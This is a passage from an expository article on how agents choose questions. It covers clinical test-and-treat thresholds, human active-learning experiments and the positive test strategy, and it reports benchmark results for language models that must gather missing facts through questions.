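These two games were selected examples, and the broader results are more mixed. In tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash published in January 2026, the value rule beat the best tuned alternatives when the penalty per question was between 0.01 and 0.05. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a confidence rule with a well-chosen limit. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, below the zero for never asking. An agent with accurate probabilities would not average below zero by following the rule, so the model probably overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

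An agent that looks only one question ahead can stop too early but, if its probabilities are accurate, never too late. If asking one more question and then deciding is better than deciding now, stopping now cannot be the best plan. But when no single question is worth asking on its own, a pair might be, as with the coins. The agent should therefore check at least some combinations before it stops, particularly when a mistake would be serious.

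### Treat, test or do neither

Medicine has a well-known version of the cost rule. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or run a test and treat only if it is positive. The right choice depends on how likely the disease is.

Start with the case where no test exists. Let $B$ be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and $H$ the net harm of treating one who does not. At a probability $p$, treatment gains $pB$ and loses $(1-p)H$, so it is worthwhile when $p$ is above

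$$p^*=\frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the classic treatment threshold, which is 0.1 when treatment has a benefit of 9 and a harm of 1. In that case, a doctor without a test should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 10%, even though most patients near that level are healthy.

Now add a test that is positive in 90% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and negative in 90% of those without it (its specificity). At a probability of 0.05, the doctor would otherwise withhold treatment. With the test, the doctor treats the patients who test positive, which helps the ill ones and harms the healthy ones:

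$$0.05\times 0.9\times 9-0.95\times 0.1\times 1=0.405-0.095=0.31$$

The test is therefore worth running if its cost and harm total less than 0.31 on the same scale. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces this calculation to Peirce, who used it in 1884 to value tornado forecasts.

At a probability of 0.005, the same sum comes to −0.06. A positive result would raise the probability of disease only to about 4%, which is still below the treatment threshold, so a sensible doctor would ignore it. The test cannot change what the doctor does, and its value is zero. The same thing happens at the other end of the scale, where even a negative result leaves treatment justified:

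| Probability of disease | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the test before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.06% | 0 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% | 0.31 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.72 |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 93% | 14% | 0 |

If the test is free, it is useful when the probability of disease is between about 1.2% and 50%. Pauker and Kassirer call the lower limit the *testing threshold* and the upper one the *test-treatment threshold*. Having the test available raises the probability above which the doctor should treat without testing from 10% to 50%. If the test costs 0.2, the range shrinks to between 3.7% and 39%, and if it costs more than 0.72, the doctor should never use it. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the upper threshold to patients with HIV and suspected tuberculosis in Uganda. Some of these patients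 are so likely to have tuberculosis that doctors would treat them even after a negative result, so they do not need the test.

The thresholds also show when to stop a series. If the probability starts at 5%, a negative result lowers it to 0.6%, where another equally accurate test is worthless. A positive result raises it to 32%, where another test is worth 0.32. Suppose the doctor has a blood test that costs 0.01 and a scan that costs 0.1, each 90% sensitive and 90% specific, with independent errors. Treating only patients who test positive on both is worth 0.355 before subtracting the costs of testing.

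Böttcher and Felder point out that the order of the tests affects only the expected cost, not this value. If the blood test comes first, 14% of patients go on to the scan, and the net value is 0.33. If the scan comes first, every patient has it, and the net value is 0.25, less than the 0.30 from the blood test alone. So tests that are cheap, harmless and likely to end the series should tend to come early.

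Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors have made little use of the original model because its treatment thresholds look implausibly far from the ones they act on. One possible reason is that patients weigh benefits and harms differently. If a patient gives the harm of unnecessary treatment twice as much weight, the treatment threshold rises from 10% to 18%. The formula can also mislead when the event that treatment should prevent also defines the disease, as with a recurrent blood clot, because it then counts the same risk twice.

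### Risk aversion and irreversible acts

The calculations so far treat a gain of 9 as nine times as important as a loss of 1. Someone who is *risk-averse* cares more about avoiding the worst outcomes. Sevim and Felder (2022) explain in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* that risk aversion favours treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain, but counts against it when the result of the treatment is uncertain.

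In an invented example, a healthy patient has a health score of 20 untreated and 19 treated, and an ill patient has 5 untreated and 14 treated, so the benefit of treatment is still 9 and the harm is still 1. Treatment works like insurance because it narrows the range of outcomes from 5–20 to 14–19. If the patient values each outcome by the square root of its score, a simple way to represent risk aversion, the treatment threshold falls from 10% to 7%. The range in which a free test is useful also moves down, to between 0.8% and 40%.

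Now suppose the patient is certainly ill, with a score of 5. An operation would raise the score to 14 if it succeeded but lower it to 1 if it failed. Going by average health, the operation is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 69%, but on the square-root scale the limit is 55%.

Many people also dislike not knowing the probabilities, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Sevim and Felder show that ambiguity aversion moves both testing thresholds in the same directions as risk aversion moves the decision to treat. But the range between the thresholds may widen or narrow, so the theory does not predict whether ambiguity-averse people will want more tests.

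Irreversibility also affects the comparison, because an irreversible act removes the chance to use later information. Suppose the benefit is still 9 and the harm 1, but the diagnosis will be certain tomorrow, and waiting a day reduces the benefit to an ill patient from 9 to 8. If the treatment is an operation, the doctor should operate today only if $9p-(1-p)$ exceeds $8p$, which requires a probability of disease, $p$, above 50%. If the treatment is a drug that the patient can stop tomorrow, and one unnecessary day of it does a harm of only 0.1, the doctor should start today at any probability above about 9%.

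Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. If the operation would no longer help the ill patient by tomorrow, the threshold for operating today returns to 10%, because the information would arrive too late to use. An agent therefore has to consider how quickly it can get an answer as well as how much the answer would reveal.

Some questions have irreversible effects, as when a biopsy injures the patient or a measurement destroys a sample. Golovin and Krause's guarantee does not cover questions that change the facts, but a POMDP can represent them. A chemist with only one sample should count the loss of all later measurements against any measurement that would destroy it.

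## What is gained by choosing questions instead of taking in what is given?

An engineer has 1,000 successive versions of a program. The early versions work, the later ones crash, and she wants to know which version introduced the fault. Testing the middle version rules out half of the possible versions, and testing the middle of what is left halves them again, so she has the answer after at most 10 tests. If she tests versions in random order, she needs about 667 tests on average, because she can be certain only after testing both the last version that works and the first that crashes. In a shuffled list of 1,000, the later of two particular items comes, on average, two-thirds of the way through.

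Random testing narrows the search most at the start. Ten random tests leave about 170 possible places on average, and 100 leave about 20, but after that the engineer could have predicted the result of nearly every test. Testing in a fixed order does slightly better, since she needs about 500 tests if she starts at the first version and works forward until one crashes.

Wrong results make the chosen tests less efficient. If one test in ten gives the wrong result, ten tests are all correct only 35% of the time, and after a single error, a simple halving search stays in the wrong part of the list. The engineer therefore has to repeat tests or track a probability for every version. At that error rate, an even split yields only 0.53 bits, so she needs an average of at least about 19 tests to be nearly certain. Errors also slow down random testing, so choosing tests still helps unless the results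 are no better than coin tosses.

Choosing questions doesn't help when the possibilities have no structure to exploit. If one of 1,000 light bulbs is faulty and an agent can test only one bulb at a time, it needs about 500 tests on average, whatever order it picks. Choosing does help if the agent can test half of the bulbs at once.

### Choosing examples and receiving someone else's

How much people learn from a test result apparently depends on who picked the test, whereas an ideal reasoner would learn the same amount either way. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, studied this by having participants learn which of two channels a television antenna picks up. The antennas vary in size and angle. In the easier version of the task, only one of these features matters. For example, all antennas above a certain size might receive the same channel.

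One group, the choosers, designed their own antennas and saw which channel each received. A second group saw randomly generated antennas. Each member of a third group was *yoked* to a chooser and saw exactly the antennas that chooser had designed. On the easier rule, the choosers classified new antennas more accurately than the people who saw random ones, by about half a standard deviation. The yoked learners did not benefit from the choosers' examples.

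MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the experiment online. Their choosers had a larger advantage over learners given random examples, 0.73 standard deviations, and also did better than yoked learners.

Markant and Gureckis attribute the difference to what each person was thinking when the example appeared. Suppose a chooser believes that the boundary lies near size 300 and designs an antenna of size 310 to check. From the result, she learns whether to move her boundary. A yoked learner who suspects that the angle matters sees the same antenna, but its angle doesn't test his idea. He could still work out what the result implies about size, but only if he were also keeping track of the possibility that size matters. People may not track many possibilities at once. In *Self-directed learning favors local, rather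 than global, uncertainty*, Markant, Settles and Gureckis found that people prefer examples that decide between two possibilities at a time.

Another explanation is that choosing makes people pay more attention. An earlier version of the experiment with 180 students, described in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (Markant and Gureckis, 2010), offers some evidence that attention is not the full explanation. Choosers who picked antennas closer to the true boundary, where an example is most informative, learned the rule better, but yoked learners who received such antennas did not. On the easier rule, these yoked learners tended to do worse, though that could have been chance.

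Attention should also help with any kind of rule. In the 2014 experiment, choosing gave no advantage when the boundary depended on a combination of size and angle, which people are less likely to think of. But the 2010 and 2016 experiments both found an advantage with that rule, so it is doubtful that the benefit disappears. Its size probably depends on how well the learner's guesses match the kind of rule being learned. Arbitrary factors can influence those guesses. *Effects of Biased Hypothesis Generation on Self-Directed Category Learning* (Markant, 2019) found that the way the features were represented affected which rules people considered.

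Receiving examples can help prepare people to choose them. MacDonald and Frank had some people receive random antennas for the first half of training and design their own in the second, while others did the reverse. Those who received antennas first improved more and designed more informative ones. Some of that improvement could come from ending with designing, the better kind of training, and the benefit was smaller for the harder rule.

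### When the asker has the wrong hypotheses

Someone who chooses questions to test a wrong hypothesis may collect only evidence that fits it. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960 when he asked people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. They could propose other sets of three numbers and hear whether each one followed the rule. Someone who guessed "increasing by two" might propose 6, 8, 10, hear "yes", and grow more confident with every similar set. The rule was "any increasing numbers", so every set that increased by two followed it, and the person would have had to try a set such as 2, 4, 7 to discover the mistake.

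Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit a *positive test strategy*, meaning that people test cases they expect to have the property in question. They argue that it's a sensible default that Wason's puzzle was designed to defeat. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would have been too broad instead of too narrow. Proposing 1, 3, 5 would then have exposed the error, and no set that broke the guessed rule could have done so.

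Positive tests work especially well for rare things. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory picks out 10 people, of whom 6 have it. The theory wrongly includes four healthy people and misses four ill ones. Examining the people it picks out reveals an error 4 times in 10, but examining the others reveals one only 4 times in 990. In general, if the theory covers about as many cases as the disease does, and a fraction $t$ of the population has the disease, positive tests are

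$$\frac{1-t}{t}$$

times as likely to reveal an error, which is 99 times here. The doctor may still prefer to examine the others if missing a case is much worse than treating a healthy person.

The advantage disappears when the theory is far too narrow, as in Wason's puzzle. Klayman and Ha describe a later experiment with the puzzle in which researchers told people that each set was either a "DAX" or a "MED", instead of saying that it did or did not follow the rule. People then treated these as two rules and looked for examples of both. Far more of them solved the puzzle, although they proposed even fewer sets that they expected not to fit.

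An assistant that calculates expected information gain can still choose the wrong questions if it has left out the true hypothesis. The tired patient might have an underactive thyroid while the assistant is considering only depression and anaemia. If it asks about low mood and poor concentration and hears "yes" to both, it becomes surer of depression, although thyroid disease can cause both symptoms. It sees no value in asking about a hoarse voice, which an underactive thyroid can cause, because neither depression nor anaemia would explain a "yes". Bayes' rule can't correct this, since a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the patient says. A fixed checklist that included the question would at least put the answer on record.

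### Language models that must ask

AR-Bench, which Zhou and colleagues published in June 2025, tests language models on three kinds of puzzle that they can't solve from the opening facts. In the detective cases, the model questions five suspects, some of whom mislead it, then names the murderer. In the situation puzzles, it asks yes/no questions to explain a strange story. In the number game, it guesses a four-digit number with no repeated digits, and learns after each guess how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. The model gets 25 rounds for each puzzle.

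| Asker | Detective cases | Situation puzzles | Number game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 43 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43 | 55 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 63 | 35 |
| Undergraduates | 80 | 67 | 100 |

The first and last columns show the percentage of puzzles solved. Naming a suspect at random would solve 20% of the detective cases. The middle column measures the overlap in text characters between the asker's explanation and the true one, only a rough guide to whether the explanation is right. The human scores come from a small trial, but the gap in the number game is too large to dismiss.

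These scores depend on both how well a model chooses questions and how well it uses the answers. In the number game, 25 random guesses would almost always leave only one number that fits the replies, so a perfect reasoner would hardly need to choose its guesses. A model that fails must be wasting guesses, misreading the replies, or both. Zhou and colleagues found that models often repeated digits they could have ruled out, and GPT-4o misunderstood the feedback in 61% of its failed games. In the detective cases, models tended to ask vague questions such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" To separate weak questions from weak reasoning, researchers need to score the questions themselves.

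AR-Bench is also less direct evidence of a gap between passive and active reasoning than its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues contrast the models' low scores with their success on other tests that supply every fact. In their own "passive" runs, they gave each model a dialogue in which another model had asked the questions, so important facts could still be missing.

Those runs resemble the yoked experiments, and the outcome depended on which model had asked the questions. GPT-4o solved 35% of the number games with its own guesses, but only 13% when it was given those of Llama-3.1-405B. Llama-3.1-8B solved none with its own guesses and 11% with the larger model's. Its score also rose from 31 to 47 in the detective cases, but fell from 43 to 29 in the situation puzzles. So a weak asker can do better with a stronger asker's questions. The results don't show whether GPT-4o did better with its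 own guesses because they were more informative or because they suited its reasoning.

In a cleaner comparison, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested answered logic problems correctly when given all the missing facts, but often failed on the same problems when they had to ask for those facts. The difficulty was therefore in getting the information, not in the logic.

### Receiving the facts in pieces

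An asker also has to cope with facts that arrive one at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this by splitting 600 complete requests, such as school maths problems and coding tasks, into small parts. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

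The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running every request ten times in each form. Splitting the request lowered scores by 39% on average. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote database queries, for example, its score fell from 97% to 44%. Models given all the parts in a single message kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause. Scores fell this much even though models often had several tries in a split conversation, which ended as soon as one was right.

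Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues estimated a model's best performance from the score it reached in roughly the top tenth of its runs, and this score fell by only 16%. But the gap between good and bad runs of the same request more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. The models often filled in missing details with assumptions, answered too early, and held on to their wrong answers as new facts arrived. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into two parts was enough to cause the problem.

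This is mainly evidence about receiving information, because a model could get every part from the simulated user without asking anything. A question could affect which part came next, but the models were not told to ask. Tests in which a model reads fixed records, such as an emergency-department study of o1-preview, provide no evidence about how well it would choose questions.

The results still matter for agents that ask questions, because asking spreads the facts over several turns. An agent might choose every question well but use the answers less effectively than if it had received them all at once. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% for the original requests. An agent could do something similar by summarizing what it has learned before deciding. Performance did not clearly drop on translation, where each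 new sentence could be handled separately, so the problem seems to arise when a late fact changes the whole answer.

### Can a model learn to experiment from recorded text?

A language model first learns from text that other people wrote, so, like the yoked learner, it reads about experiments that somebody else chose. Records can also mislead about causes. If healthy people are more likely to take vitamins, records will link vitamins with good health even if the vitamins do nothing, and more records of the same kind won't correct this. An experimenter who decides at random who takes the vitamins can find out whether they work. *Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012) lists access to information that passive observation cannot provide as one of the advantages of controlling one's own learning.

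*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that recordings can nevertheless teach a learner how to experiment. A strategy such as "change one thing at a time, see what it affects, then use what works" is the same whatever the causes turn out to be. Agents trained to imitate recorded experts, then allowed to experiment on new systems, found and used causal links that had never appeared in their training. Language models trained only to predict the next word could also apply such strategies to new cases after reading a few examples of experiments with explanations. In both cases the learner had to run experiments after training, because the recordings did not contain the new links.

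AR-Bench has since given more mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-70B a few worked examples, its score rose from 40 to 61 in the detective cases and from 54 to 67 in the situation puzzles, and its questions uncovered somewhat more of the key facts. In the number game, which depends more on exact deduction, its score rose only from 8 to 9.

Further training on recorded questions improved the questions even less. After such training, Llama-3.1-8B doubled its score in the detective cases from 31 to 62, but its dialogues uncovered only 35% of the key facts, down from 43%, so better questions do not explain the higher score. It still solved none of the number games. Zhou and colleagues point out that the training examples contained questions without the reasoning behind them. The number-game examples were also flawed because the researchers selected guesses with more correct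 digits, which do not always rule out the most numbers.

The success of newer models does not show whether a model can learn to experiment well from text alone, because many of them were also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score for the outcome. Those that experiment well may have learned to do so from their own attempts.

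## How are question-asking agents tested, and how well do they do?

An agent's final answer is a poor measure of how well it asks questions, as the medical test MediQ showed in the first section. The model that did well there from the opening facts alone, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, picked the right answer in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the set. When Huang and colleagues gave it the full record, it reached 86% to 91%. Asking could therefore add at most 22 to 28 percentage points, and a model that asked badly would still seem to do fairly well.

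Test designers can reduce this problem by running the same puzzle several times with different hidden answers, so that an agent that always makes the same guess can't be right every time. They can also give separate scores for the information an agent gathered and for its final answer. MT-InfoSeek, the set of tests that Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, does both.

### From one missing fact to several

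MT-InfoSeek builds on QuestBench, a 2025 test by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang. QuestBench gives a model a logic, planning or maths problem with one fact missing and checks whether the model asks for that fact. Because one good question is enough to get it, the test can't measure whether a model follows up on an answer or stops asking at the right time.

The newer problems can lack up to four facts. A set of further facts is *sufficient* if learning them, whatever they turn out to be, would leave only one answer that fits the rules and all the known facts. The smallest such set is a *minimal sufficient set*, and its size, $k$, is the number of facts the problem lacks. For the four swimming animals in the first section, $k=3$, although one question is enough if the animal is the shark.

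The 5,251 problems come from five areas:

- **Logic.** The model gets rules about a person called Alice, for example that she is smart if she is plain and proud. It asks about one trait at a time and must decide whether she has some other trait.
- **Mathematics.** School-style problems, written as equations, lack some of their quantities.
- **Biology.** Genes in a network switch each other on and off, and the model asks about their starting values to predict where the network will settle.
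- **Medicine.** The model follows a diagnostic pathway from a textbook without seeing it, choosing from a list of permitted questions.
- **General knowledge.** The model plays Twenty Questions and writes its own questions, so there is no fixed $k$.

Each logic problem appears once with "yes" as the true answer and once with "no". The opening facts are the same both times, so a model that never asked anything would be right half the time. A program answers the model's questions, and when more than one reply would be truthful, it picks the one that leaves the most possibilities open, so it is hard to finish early through luck.

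Gemini 3 Flash shows why the information and the answer need separate scores. On logic problems with three missing facts, it gathered enough information in 40.5% of runs but answered correctly in 67.5%. If a model is always right when it has enough information and tosses a coin when it doesn't, its expected accuracy is

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}$$

where $s$ is its final sufficiency, the share of runs in which the gathered facts determined the answer. For Gemini 3 Flash this comes to 70%, so guessing could explain all of its extra right answers.

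### How the models compare

The table gives percentages for problems with three missing facts. The logic and gene columns show final sufficiency, and the medical column shows final accuracy on cases where the permitted questions included ten sets of irrelevant questions.

| Model | Logic | Gene networks | Medical pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5 | 80.2 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 57.5 | 55.7 |
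| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.0 | 88.3 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5 | 23.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 27.5 | 24.6 | 38.1 |

A different model leads in each column, so a model's score in one area is a poor guide to how well it will ask questions in another. The stronger models score almost the same in mathematics. GPT-5-mini gathered enough information in at least 99.8% of runs, even on a harder version of the test that Huang and colleagues built because the original was too easy. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking did far worse on the harder version. With four quantities missing, it asked for 1.1 of them on average and had enough information in 26% of runs.

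Models also got worse at judging how many facts were missing as the number rose. Asked how many facts a logic problem was missing, GPT-5 was right 93.5% of the time when the answer was one, 50% when it was two, and 25.5% when it was three. On problems with two missing facts, the models together guessed too low about four times as often as too high. When GPT-5 was told that three facts were missing and had to name them all in advance, it picked the right set only 16.5% of the time.

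Yet GPT-5 gathered enough information in 95.5% of its conversations about such problems. An agent evidently doesn't need a complete plan at the start if it can adjust after each reply. It can also recover from a bad first question. When the first question missed but the second uncovered a needed fact, 12 of 14 models ended with enough information almost as often as when the first question uncovered one, with a gap of at most five percentage points.

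On the logic problems with three missing facts, GPT-5 also kept asking questions in 81.5% of runs after it had enough information. The sufficiency score doesn't penalize this, so GPT-5's lead on logic might shrink if each question lowered the score. With gene networks, it asked too many questions in only about 8% of runs, but its final sufficiency fell from 95.6% with one missing fact to 62.8% with four.

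### When the order matters

The order of questions matters in a clinic, where one finding determines which test makes sense next. In one of the medical pathways, for example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Order may also matter for a language model, although it makes no difference to a perfect reasoner who ends up with the same facts.

Huang and colleagues compared runs in which GPT-5-mini had obtained all three missing facts. The model gave the right recommendation in 82% of the 61 runs where it asked for them in the textbook's order and in 62% of the 60 where it did not. This doesn't prove that the order caused the difference, because a model that recognizes a case is more likely both to ask in the right order and to know the answer.

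In a further experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini all 59 textbook pathways to consult. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 88%, and it rarely asked questions in the wrong order. This suggests that much of the original difficulty was in knowing what this particular medical textbook recommends. Even with the pathways, the model often failed to collect all the facts, and in those runs its accuracy was only about 70%.

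### Evidence of stopping too early

The instructions for the logic problems told models that the opening facts were insufficient and that they should not guess, but many still answered too soon. To measure the effect of answering early, Huang and colleagues took problems with three missing facts and rejected any answer given before the third question. The models could still choose what to ask. Final sufficiency rose from 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and from 56% to 65.7% for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed no clear change.

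So the Qwen models could often find the missing facts but did not keep looking. However, the rejection was a hint that they needed more information. An agent at work gets no such hint unless somebody notices its mistake.

Detecting early stopping from inside the model would help. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (June 2026), Mehta and Datta looked for signs of early stopping in a model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for documents. For each question, they compared the ten runs' hidden states at the fourth step. When the hidden states were more alike, the runs later varied less in length (correlation −0.35).

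Similar hidden states indicate that repeated runs have settled into the same behaviour, but not that the behaviour is right. The average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent mostly got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be chance. The measure also adds little to simpler ones. Runs that had retrieved similar text behaved similarly, and once Mehta and Datta accounted for this, the link between hidden states and behaviour disappeared. On the harder half of the questions, there was no link even before this adjustment.

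The measure also can't show that an agent settled too soon, since an agent with decisive evidence should settle. To call a decision premature, a researcher has to know that the available facts still allowed another answer. Final sufficiency can establish this in a puzzle with known rules, but nobody has an equivalent for an open-ended search. For now, hidden states might help researchers decide which questions deserve more runs or a human check. Mehta and Datta could identify the most and least variable questions fairly well from three unfinished runs of each.

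### Twenty Questions and guessing cities

By 1966, psychologists were using Twenty Questions to study how people ask questions. In 2023, Leonardo Bertolazzi and colleagues used it to measure the expected information gain of ChatGPT's questions. The game is still difficult for more recent models. In Huang and colleagues' version, GPT-5 identified 54% of 111 common animals, places, foods and objects. Most models made good progress with broad early questions but struggled to tell apart the similar candidates that remained.

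*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) uses a game with fewer possible targets to measure the value of each question more exactly. The target is one of the world's 40 largest cities, so the initial uncertainty is $\log_2 40$, or 5.32 bits. One model asks yes/no questions, a second answers them, and a third crosses off the cities that no longer fit. The asker has 30 turns to name the city. In some games it sees the list of remaining cities, and in others it sees only the conversation.

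The study, from January 2026, also compared models with and without written reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before it replies:

| Asker | Written reasoning | Wins with the list | Wins without the list | Bits gained without the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 100% | 81% | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 77% | 8% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 100% | 94% | 5.32 |
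| Qwen3-30B-A3B | no | 100% | 10% | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | 100% | 93% | 5.11 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B usually came close to finding the target but then failed to name it. By the end of an average game, it had gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, and the remaining 0.37 bits correspond to between one and two cities. The jump from 8% to 94% with reasoning is therefore not strong evidence that reasoning leads to better questions.

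Conflicting instructions may be part of the cause. The asker was supposed to avoid questions that reveal the specific target, but it could win only by naming the city. Written reasoning might help a model detect this conflict instead of following the instruction literally. This can't be the full explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of its games under the same instructions without written reasoning. Reasoning also improved the questions. When Qwen3-8B could see the list, its questions gained 0.65 bits of information per turn with reasoning and 0.42 without.

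Halving the list each time would identify a city after 5.4 questions on average, plus at most one more to name it. The best model needed 7.1 turns with the list, which is close to the ideal, and 14.9 without it. The instructions did not mention that there were only 40 candidate cities, and a question that divides all the world's cities evenly may divide these 40 unevenly. Some of the apparent inefficiency may therefore come from the model searching a larger set than the one used for scoring.

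Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that models considered in their reasoning but did not ask. Without the list, Qwen3-8B considered almost ten questions per turn and chose the most informative one only 19% of the time. This figure makes its choices look worse than they were, because informativeness was calculated using the true answer, which the asker did not know. In games with the list, the best question that the larger Qwen model considered would have gained an average of 1.40 bits. No yes/no question has an *expected* gain above one bit, so many of these questions must have been unlikely guesses that happened to be right, and an asker that avoided them may have been choosing well.

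### Facts that change a plan

These games reward an agent for identifying something, but an agent that plans deliveries or staff shifts needs only the facts that affect its plan. Ask2Decide tests whether models look for those facts. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced the test and reports results for newer models than the other tests used.

The benchmark has 43 planning tasks. In one, the agent must schedule door-to-door rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 has to be back by 11:40, but today the deadline is 10:00. Only the *operator*, the person or simulated user who answers the agent's questions, knows this. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. Knowing this second deadline doesn't change the best plan, though it sounds just as important as the first. Tang and colleagues call such a matched but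 useless fact a *twin*.

A program that finds the best plan for each task also calculates how much each hidden fact matters. It first gives every plan $x$ a loss $\ell$. The loss is 1 if nobody could carry out the plan, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a hidden fact $h$ is then

$$\Delta_h=\min_x\max\{\ell(x;\text{without }h),\ \ell(x;\text{with }h)\}$$

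For each plan, the program compares the loss if the fact holds with the loss if it doesn't, and takes the larger. It then finds the plan for which this larger loss is smallest. If the result is zero, one plan is best in both cases and the agent can ignore the fact. Unlike the value of information, this measure doesn't require a probability for the fact.

A fact can be bad news without helping the agent make a better decision. In a task about blending sweets, two ingredient prices have changed, and both changes lower the best possible profit. The new price of glucose syrup doesn't change the best recipe, so it has a value of zero once the agent knows the other facts. The new price of maltose changes the recipe and has a value of 0.093.

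Tang and colleagues ran four models on every task. The last two columns show what share of the useful facts and what share of the twins the operator had disclosed before the agent submitted its first plan.

| Model | First plan unworkable | Questions per task | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 8.2 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 3.9 | 39% | 32% |
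| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 5.9 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 0.6 | 3% | 0% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable. Most of the failures therefore came from missing information. On the larger tasks, some models also had trouble planning.

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models learned useful facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than twins, and this preference disappeared on the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions on each of 17 such tasks and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

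The comparison with twins probably makes the models look less discerning than they are. Before asking, the agent doesn't know that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. The answer might have been 9:00, which could have ruled out its plan, so a careful planner might ask about both vehicles. But the benchmark usually scores a fact by comparing the records with what turned out to be true, while a value-of-information calculation would average over all the answers the agent thought possible. This difference doesn't account for the useful facts that the models miss, which are about half or more of the total.

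The rules also make the tasks harder than some real conversations. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, because otherwise an agent could ask for "any other constraints" and learn them all at once. A real dispatcher might well answer that question by mentioning the early return. Not being able to ask it is a serious disadvantage on a large task with many vehicles or flights and at most 15 replies from the operator.

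If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. These revisions reduced the share of unworkable plans to between 42% and 58%. GLM-5.3 Flash's share fell from 98% to 58% even though it asked almost nothing, so a score based on the final plan would have hidden how little it asked. A rejection also comes too late if the agent has already carried out its plan.

### Do simulated users answer like people?

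Most of these tests use a program to answer the questions, and how it answers can affect the results. GPT-5 scored 54% in Twenty Questions when GPT-5-mini gave the answers, but 40% on the same 111 targets when an open Qwen model did.

A simulated answerer can make obvious mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked 200 replies in their medical tests and found that 7% clearly did not match the question. In one case, the model asked what type of hair loss the patient had, and the answerer treated this as a question about how long it had lasted.

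A simulated user can also be accurate but too helpful. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. They compared the people's 321 replies with those of an ordinary simulated user, a language model with a single set of instructions. People left out the fact that would have corrected a wrong plan in 43% of their replies to such plans, often saying only that the plan was wrong, while the simulated user left it out in 7%. The simulated user's replies were also longer, averaging 35 characters compared with 24.

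Extra help from the simulated user after a mistake should make the agent look better at recovering. The results fit this, though the difference is small. The final plan was unworkable in 6.1% of runs with the simulated user and 7.6% with people. First plans were unworkable more often with the simulated user (48.5%) than with people (32.9%), possibly because people disclosed slightly more facts per reply. An unrealistic simulated user can therefore raise or lower an agent's scores.

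The researchers used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated user, which left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies. Across eleven measures of how people answer, it was on average about half as far from the human replies as the ordinary version was. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the researchers set its behaviour using many of the same sessions. The realistic version gave a wrong or invented answer about 1% of the time, while the ordinary version never did.

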